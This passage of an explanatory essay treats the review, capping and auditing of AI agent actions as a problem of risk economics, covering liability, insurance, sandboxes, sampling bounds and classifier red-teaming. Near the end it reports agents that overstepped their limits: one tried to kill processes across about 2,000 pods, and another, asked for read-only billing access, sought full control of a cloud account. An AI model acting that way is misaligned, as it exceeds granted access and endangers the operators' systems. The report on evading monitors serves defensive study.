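Sharing doubles the chance of a $50 million bill but almost eliminates the chance of a $110 million one. No single harm can cost a member more than $100 million, so a larger bill requires at least two huge harms at once. A pool therefore protects its members from ruin if it is large enough that each can afford its share of a harm at the cap. If the members underestimate the cap, the pool may make ruin more likely.

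Chen and colleagues also find that firms holding such losses would not share them with one another in a market if the losses were uncapped. The firms may still gain by transferring them to outsiders who have no such losses and can tolerate more risk.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful for AI agents. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so a single defect could harm many members of a pool at once. They expect the most extreme losses to need other arrangements, such as catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer owned by the model developers, and government backstops.

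### Who bears the tail

So far the firm has counted every dollar of harm as its own loss. Now suppose that low-tier harms fall on outsiders, who can sue, and that the whole firm is worth $10 million to its owners, including its future profits. The owners' losses are then capped at $10 million. If a harm reaches its own cap of $1 billion, the owners lose $10 million and the victims bear the rest.

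| At α = 0.7 | Owners' losses only | Everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss cap | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Loss that one review prevents | $4.04 | $16.64 |
| Net result of a $5 review | −$0.96 | +$11.64 |
| Break-even harm probability | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 33,300 |

Each month, skipping review saves the owners $950,000 and costs society as a whole $11.5 million. The owners' threshold is about four times too high, even though they estimated every quantity correctly and weighed the costs rationally.

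The gap shrinks as the tail gets lighter. At α = 1.1, limiting losses to $10 million lowers the mean harm by only 17%, because less of the expected loss comes from harms that the firm couldn't pay for. At α = 3, the difference is negligible. Larger firms also have better incentives. At α = 0.7, a firm worth more than about $20 million would review the tier out of self-interest, although it would still spend too little on improving the reviews.

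Shavell (1986) analyses this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is *judgment proof* if it can't fully pay what a court orders. In Shavell's model, the people who might cause an accident have assets worth less than the harm it would do. If they are liable for any harm they cause, they take too little care because they face only part of the loss.

### What liability rules and insurance can do

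The incentive depends on the liability rule. Under *strict liability*, the firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that the incentives under the two rules diverge when the injurer can't pay in full. The firm worth $10 million shows why. Suppose that the negligence standard requires a review of every action. The owners' expected cost per action is then:

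| | Skip the review | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5.05 | $6.01 |
| Negligence | $5.05 | $5.00 |

Under strict liability, the owners pay for the review and still bear the harms it misses, so they skip it. Under negligence, a review also frees them from liability for those harms, so reviewing leaves them better off, but by only 5 cents. A firm worth less than about $9.7 million would skip the review under either rule. Negligence also leaves the victims to bear the harms that reviewers miss, and it works only if a court can tell whether the firm reviewed the action properly.

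Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers two further remedies. One is to let only firms with enough assets take part in a dangerous activity. In the example, a minimum of just over $20 million would be enough to make the owners review. But such a rule can also shut out small firms whose work would have been worth its risks.

The other remedy is to make insurance compulsory. Its effect on incentives depends on whether the insurer can check which actions the firm reviews. Suppose a policy covers harms up to $1 billion and is priced to cover only expected claims. The premium should be $20.80 for an unreviewed action and $4.16 for a reviewed one. If the insurer can check, a reviewed action costs the firm $9.16 including the $5 review, less than half the cost of an unreviewed one. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way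 and the firm saves $5 by skipping review. Insurance can then make things worse, because an uninsured firm worth $100 million would have reviewed the tier to protect its own money, and full insurance removes that reason.

Most current insurance for AI agents is closer to the second case. Trout and colleagues say most of the exposure is covered by general policies that neither mention it nor charge for it, so a firm can't lower its premiums by reviewing carefully. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, which leaves the firm to bear them up to the value of its assets and the victims to bear the rest. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers test agents directly, require regular evaluations, and work with model providers to monitor a customer's controls.

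Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated a market of 300 firms in which a language model made the firms' decisions. They ran the simulation three times with insurance and three times without. With insurance, an average of 1.33 firms went bankrupt, compared with 4.33 without it, and 84% of firms ended up using AI, compared with 75%. But the simulation held moral hazard constant, meaning insured firms couldn't become less careful, so it can't show whether insurance would lead to more review or less.

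## Capping and sampling the actions that run without review

So far the invented firm has had to guess the loss cap, M. It can also set the cap by limiting what its agents can do, and then check a random sample of low-tier actions for harms that nobody would otherwise notice.

### What a lower cap is worth

As we saw, at α = 0.7 reviewing the low tier is worth the cost under a $1 billion cap but not under a $10 million one. If the firm can lower M to $10 million, it should let the whole tier run unreviewed.

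Capping is also cheaper than reviewing. Under the old cap, reviewing every low-tier action costs $4.95 million a month and leaves an expected loss of $4.1 million, a total of about $9.1 million. Under the new cap, with no review, the expected loss is $5 million. The firm therefore saves money if the limits cost it less than about $4.1 million a month. They will cost something because some useful actions will exceed them, but if one low-tier action in ten did so and needed a $5 review, that would add only about $500,000 a month.

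| Loss cap, M | Mean harm at α = 0.7 | Loss one review averts | Review pays if the tail index is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $208,000 | $16.64 | 0.82 |
| $10 million | $50,500 | $4.04 | 0.67 |
| $1 million | $24,100 | $1.93 | 0.50 |
| $62,500 | $9,200 | $0.74 | never pays |

A $1 million cap settles the question across the range of published tail indices for similar losses, which go down to about 0.6, but a $10 million cap doesn't quite. In the last row, the tail index no longer matters, because the mean harm can't exceed the cap, M. If M is no higher than the break-even mean harm, c/(q × p), reviewing the whole tier can't save more than it costs, however heavy the tail is. An operator that can enforce a cap this low still has to know p, q and c, but it doesn't need the tail index, which is the hardest to estimate.

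### Which losses each limit bounds

No single limit caps every kind of loss.

| Limit | Loss it bounds | Loss it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Damage to files and systems outside it | Damage inside it, and leaks over any connection it allows |
| Spending or rate limit | Money spent or actions taken in a given period | Harm that needs little money and few actions, such as one leaked password |
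| Narrow permissions | Damage through tools and data the agent can't use | Misuse of the ones it can |
| Staged rollout | The number of machines a fault reaches before someone notices | Faults that appear only after the last stage |
| Undo period | Deletions and edits that someone notices in time | Leaked data, and anything noticed too late |
| Hard denial | The actions on the list | The same harm by a route not on the list |

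Leaks are the hardest harms to cap because a firm can't recall data that has left its network, whereas it can restore a deleted file from a backup. Controlling network access therefore matters as much as controlling file access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs with network access off by default. For its own staff, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations, blocks some sites, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar destinations.

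A sandbox works even when the agent or its reviewer is wrong. The programmer Simon Willison prefers fixed limits on files and network connections for this reason, and distrusts protections that rely on an AI's judgement because they can produce different results for the same input. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability.

Permissions tend to widen over time. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of active command-line users had written their own rules to let shell commands run, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI recommends approving precise commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, instead of every command in a language such as Python. OpenAI also lets administrators set limits that users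 cannot override. Even a narrow permission can be unsafe. Willison points out that Claude Code's default permissions let agents install the software packages a project lists, which is dangerous if an attacker has tampered with one.

Claude Code checks a user's own hard denials before it runs the classifier, so a classifier mistake can't let a prohibited action through. The hard denial against sending code or secrets to outsiders is weaker because it depends on the classifier, which never approves an action it recognises as a leak but can fail to recognise one.

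An undo period helps only if there is a good copy to restore. A command that discards recent edits to a project does little harm if the developer has saved them in version control, but otherwise it may destroy a day's work. Anthropic's classifier now receives information about which edits are unsaved before it evaluates such a command.

A cap on each action doesn't cap a fault that repeats. If the firm limits every payment to $500 and its agents make 10,000 payments a month, one fault could still cost $5 million. The loss from a repeated fault is at most

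loss per action × actions per hour × hours until someone stops it.

With a limit of 100 payments an hour and a check every eight hours, the same fault could cost at most $400,000. Staged rollout, which CrowdStrike adopted after its outage, also limits the damage a fault can do before someone catches it.

These limits also apply only within the firm. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address.

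### Why harms in the low tier go unrecorded

A cap limits how bad an unreviewed harm can be but doesn't measure how often such harms occur. Some harms are obvious, such as a service crash, but others, such as a quiet leak or a wrong figure in a report, may never be recorded. If the firm trains its risk score on past reviews, the score will get better at detecting the kinds of harm it already flags but no better at detecting the rest.

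Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues described the general difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. Researchers can see whether a defendant fails to return to court only if a judge released that defendant, and judges don't release people at random. A model that looks accurate on released defendants may be badly wrong about the others.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem with small loans. The lender's records included outcomes for loans that a loan officer approved and the AI system would have refused, but not for loans that the officer refused and the system would have approved. D'Amour calls the second group the ambiguous set, and the larger it is, the less the lender can learn about the system from its records.

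The firm has an ambiguous set too. Suppose it is considering a new risk score that would flag 10,000 actions a month, 7,000 of which the current score already flags. Reviewers found 350 harmful actions among those 7,000. Nobody has reviewed the other 3,000, so anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5% of the actions the new score would flag could be harmful.

Lakkaraju and colleagues get round this by using differences in leniency between judges. The firm could do something similar if one of its teams reviews more of its actions than the rest and the teams do similar work. The firm can also go back and check what happened after an unreviewed action, whereas a court can't observe what a defendant who was refused bail would have done if released.

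### Apple tasting

The learning problem is called apple tasting, a name from *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992). A learner sees a series of apples and decides whether to taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out what an apple was like only by tasting it, which corresponds to the firm reviewing an action.

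The remedy is to taste some apples that the learner would otherwise discard. In their fuller paper, *Apple tasting* (2000), the three researchers convert a learner that needs feedback on every case into one that needs it only on the cases it accepts. Let T be the number of cases. Suppose that with full feedback the learner would make at most M₊ needless reviews and M₋ misses. As Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) report in another paper called *Apple Tasting*, the converted learner makes an expected total of at most

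M₊ + 2√(T × M₋) mistakes.

The square root comes from balancing needless reviews against misses when the firm reviews a random share r of the actions it would otherwise let run. This adds at most r × T needless reviews. Each lesson also takes longer, because on average 1/r harmful actions go by before the firm reviews one, so the M₋ lessons take M₋/r misses. The sum of needless reviews and misses is smallest when r = √(M₋/T).

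With a million actions, 100 needless reviews and ten misses, the bound rises from 110 mistakes to about 6,400, and the best sampling rate is 0.32%. The bound describes a worst case and treats a needless review and a miss as equally bad. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless review, then by the same reasoning the best rate is ten times higher, at 3.2%.

*Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a learner can manage without random choice, though with a somewhat larger bound in some cases. But an agent can't anticipate a random audit. In the scheme in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), an auditor that uses few resources screens a model's answers, and each answer it doesn't flag still has a fixed chance of going to a judge that uses more. The draw happens after the answer and the flag are final, and neither the model nor the auditor can see it.

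A firm that keeps good records can audit a random sample of actions after they have run. OpenAI's logs for Codex, for example, include the user's request, the approval decisions, the results of each tool and any blocked connections. These audits don't delay the actions, but they happen too late to prevent harm from them.

### What a clean record proves

If the firm audits 1% of its low tier, it checks 9,900 actions a month and finds about one harm. It will almost certainly find none that reach the cap, and it is unclear how much that should reassure the firm.

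Surgeons face the same question about complications they have never seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper bound on an event's probability at about 3/n if the event hasn't occurred in n cases. This approximates the exact limit given earlier for severe test cases, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and works well when n is more than about 30. For example, a surgeon who has done 300 operations without cutting a bile duct can claim only that the risk is probably below 1%.

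The firm can combine this rule with its cap. Cap-sized harms alone don't justify a review if their probability is below c/(q × M). For the upper bound, 3/n, to be below that figure, the number of clean audits must satisfy

n > 3 × q × M/c.

| Loss cap, M | Highest acceptable probability | Clean audits needed | Time for the low tier to produce that many actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 160 million | 480 million | 40 years |
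| $10 million | 1 in 1.6 million | 4.8 million | 5 months |
| $100,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 48,000 | a day and a half |

With a $1 billion cap, the proof is not feasible. At any cap, it is also expensive if an audit costs as much as a review, since n audits at c each cost 3 × q × M, or 2.4 times the cap. The firm would spend $24 million to rule out a $10 million harm. With automated audits at 2 cents each, the same 4.8 million audits would cost $96,000.

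The firm may also fail the test when its rate of cap-sized harms is acceptable. At α = 0.7 and a $10 million cap, one low-tier action in 6.3 million causes a cap-sized harm. That rate is well below the acceptable level, but the firm would still have about an even chance of finding at least one such harm in 4.8 million audits. The test also leaves out smaller harms. A review averts $2.77 of loss from these on average, so a $5 review pays for itself if it averts another $2.23 from cap-sized harms. Allowing for the smaller harms raises the requirement to about 10.8 million audits.

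The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- The actions are independent. If every hundred of them run the same script, 4.8 million audits may be worth no more than 48,000.
- Conditions stay the same. Five months of clean audits describe the agents, tools and tasks of those five months.
- The audits recognise harm when they see it. If an audit catches only the same share q as a review, the bound becomes 3/(q × n), the catch rate cancels out, and n must exceed 3 × M/c, which is 6 million at a $10 million cap. If audits caught only 13.6% of harms, like Anthropic's testers, the firm would need about 35 million.

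### A bound is not a best estimate

Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002) against using 3/n in a decision as if it were the likely probability. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8% with 3/13,000 as the false positive rate, but at 5.3% with the average of the values the researchers thought plausible, so the cautious error rate made the danger to her look smaller.

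A cautiously high bound is at least safe for the firm, because it leads to more review. But the amount of evidence the firm needs depends on its starting assumption. If it starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its average estimate after n clean audits is about 1/n, and 1.6 million clean audits are enough at a $10 million cap. Another common starting assumption halves that number. Winkler and colleagues consider both assumptions unrealistic for rare events and would have the firm use what it already knows, such as how its sandbox works.

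*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds also compounds their pessimism. If the firm divided 4.8 million clean audits among ten equal classes of action and averaged the ten bounds, its figure for the whole tier would be ten times the bound it would get by pooling the audits.

### The limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a requirement that a critical aircraft system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. They show that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for some period without failing, the chance that it will survive another period of the same length is 50%. To have even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer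 would need to have already seen a billion, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

Stronger prior beliefs would shorten the test, but they need evidence of their own. In one example, an observer who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe that figure from the start.

Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that the doubt then shifts to other questions, such as whether the test can be trusted to recognise a failure. Automated audits at 2 cents each have the same weakness. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set any fixed limit on what testing can prove, since that depends on the system and the evidence.

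The firm can often make its worst action ten times less harmful, which an aircraft maker can't do with a crash. Each tenfold cut in M, the harm from that worst action, cuts the number of audits tenfold.

### Sampling where the large losses are

A simple random sample consists mostly of actions that could never do much damage. Suppose only 5% of low-tier actions touch systems where a $10 million loss is possible. To show that harms as large as the cap don't justify reviewing the whole tier, the firm can audit that 5% alone, which takes 240,000 clean audits instead of 4.8 million. This works only if the sandbox and permissions prevent the other 95% from causing such a loss. To decide whether to review the dangerous 5% separately, the firm still needs 4.8 million clean audits.

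To estimate the total loss with a fixed number of audits, the firm should sample each class at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of its losses. For rare harms, this is roughly the typical severity times √p, where p is the probability that an action does harm. If two classes are equally likely to do harm but the losses in one are 100 times as large, the firm should sample that class at 100 times the rate of the other.

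The firm must then weight its findings to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose it audits one in ten of the 49,500 dangerous actions and finds six harms, and audits one in 40 of the other 940,500 and finds one. Each of the first six represents ten harms and the seventh represents 40, so the estimate is 100 harms in the tier, or about 1 in 9,900 actions. Without weights, seven harms in some 28,500 audits would suggest a rate more than twice as high. The weighted estimate is noisy because a single finding accounts for 40% of it.

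Every class should have a sampling rate above zero, or the estimate will omit its harms. Angell and colleagues took a similar precaution when they used an unsafe version of a model to estimate how often the original gave harmful answers. Their method can blend some of the original model back in, so that any answer the original could give has some chance of being sampled.

A small pilot audit can show which records to check next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses one on LinkedIn records labelled by a language model. In a pilot of 350 records, the model's misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias in the final statistics (90% interval 58% to 99%), so the method audits only unflagged records in the second round. With an extra rule about location, the misses' share fell to 51%, and the method splits the second round between flagged and unflagged records.

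An operator can also adjust the auditing as results come in. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) gives a method that keeps the share of errors escaping review close to a chosen limit, however poor the confidence scores are. The method assumes that auditors are always right and that every audit costs the same. It also measures errors by number, not by dollars lost. At α = 0.7, the largest 5% of the firm's harms account for 88% of the expected loss even with a $10 million cap, so a method that misses only 5% of errors could still miss the ones that cause most of the loss.

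### Planting test cases among the audits

The firm should plant harmless copies of dangerous actions among its audits as well as its reviews. The share of these copies that auditors catch is the q to use in the bound above.

An organization that tests its automated checks should withhold some of the test cases from the people who improve those checks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of the ones that got past the auto mode classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the unseen set are better evidence because Anthropic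 could not have tuned the classifier to it. Anthropic cautions that the 7% is the miss rate for attacks built to defeat the classifier, not for ordinary traffic.

### When to set a new threshold

A near miss that a reviewer stopped at the last moment should count as much as a completed disaster, because p does not take review into account. One cap-sized event in n audits raises the 95% upper bound on p from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A firm that had just reached 4.8 million clean audits would then need 7.6 million audits in total to reach the same bound.

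Near misses can also show that the cap was wrong. Inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. Another agent, which a user had asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to get a role with full control of the cloud account. After such an attempt, the operator should work out what M would have been if it had succeeded. Attempts to get a wider role are especially serious because the role would raise the cap on every later action.

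A new tool or data source means reassessing M before agents start using it, and a new reviewer means measuring q again with new seeded cases. A new model is harder to handle because it may change p for every kind of action at once. Littlewood and Strigini similarly note that a software repair can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to be confident that it hasn't except to run the program for a long time again.

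A good record with earlier models gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of another success after n successes in a row as (n + 1)/(n + 2), for someone with no prior opinion. After ten model updates that did not raise the risk, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will. The firm should therefore audit more heavily after each update and return to the old rate as clean results accumulate.

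A session's risk can change before anyone has time to recalculate the review threshold, so some products respond automatically. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Both products treat repeated refusals as a sign that the session has become riskier than the threshold was set for.
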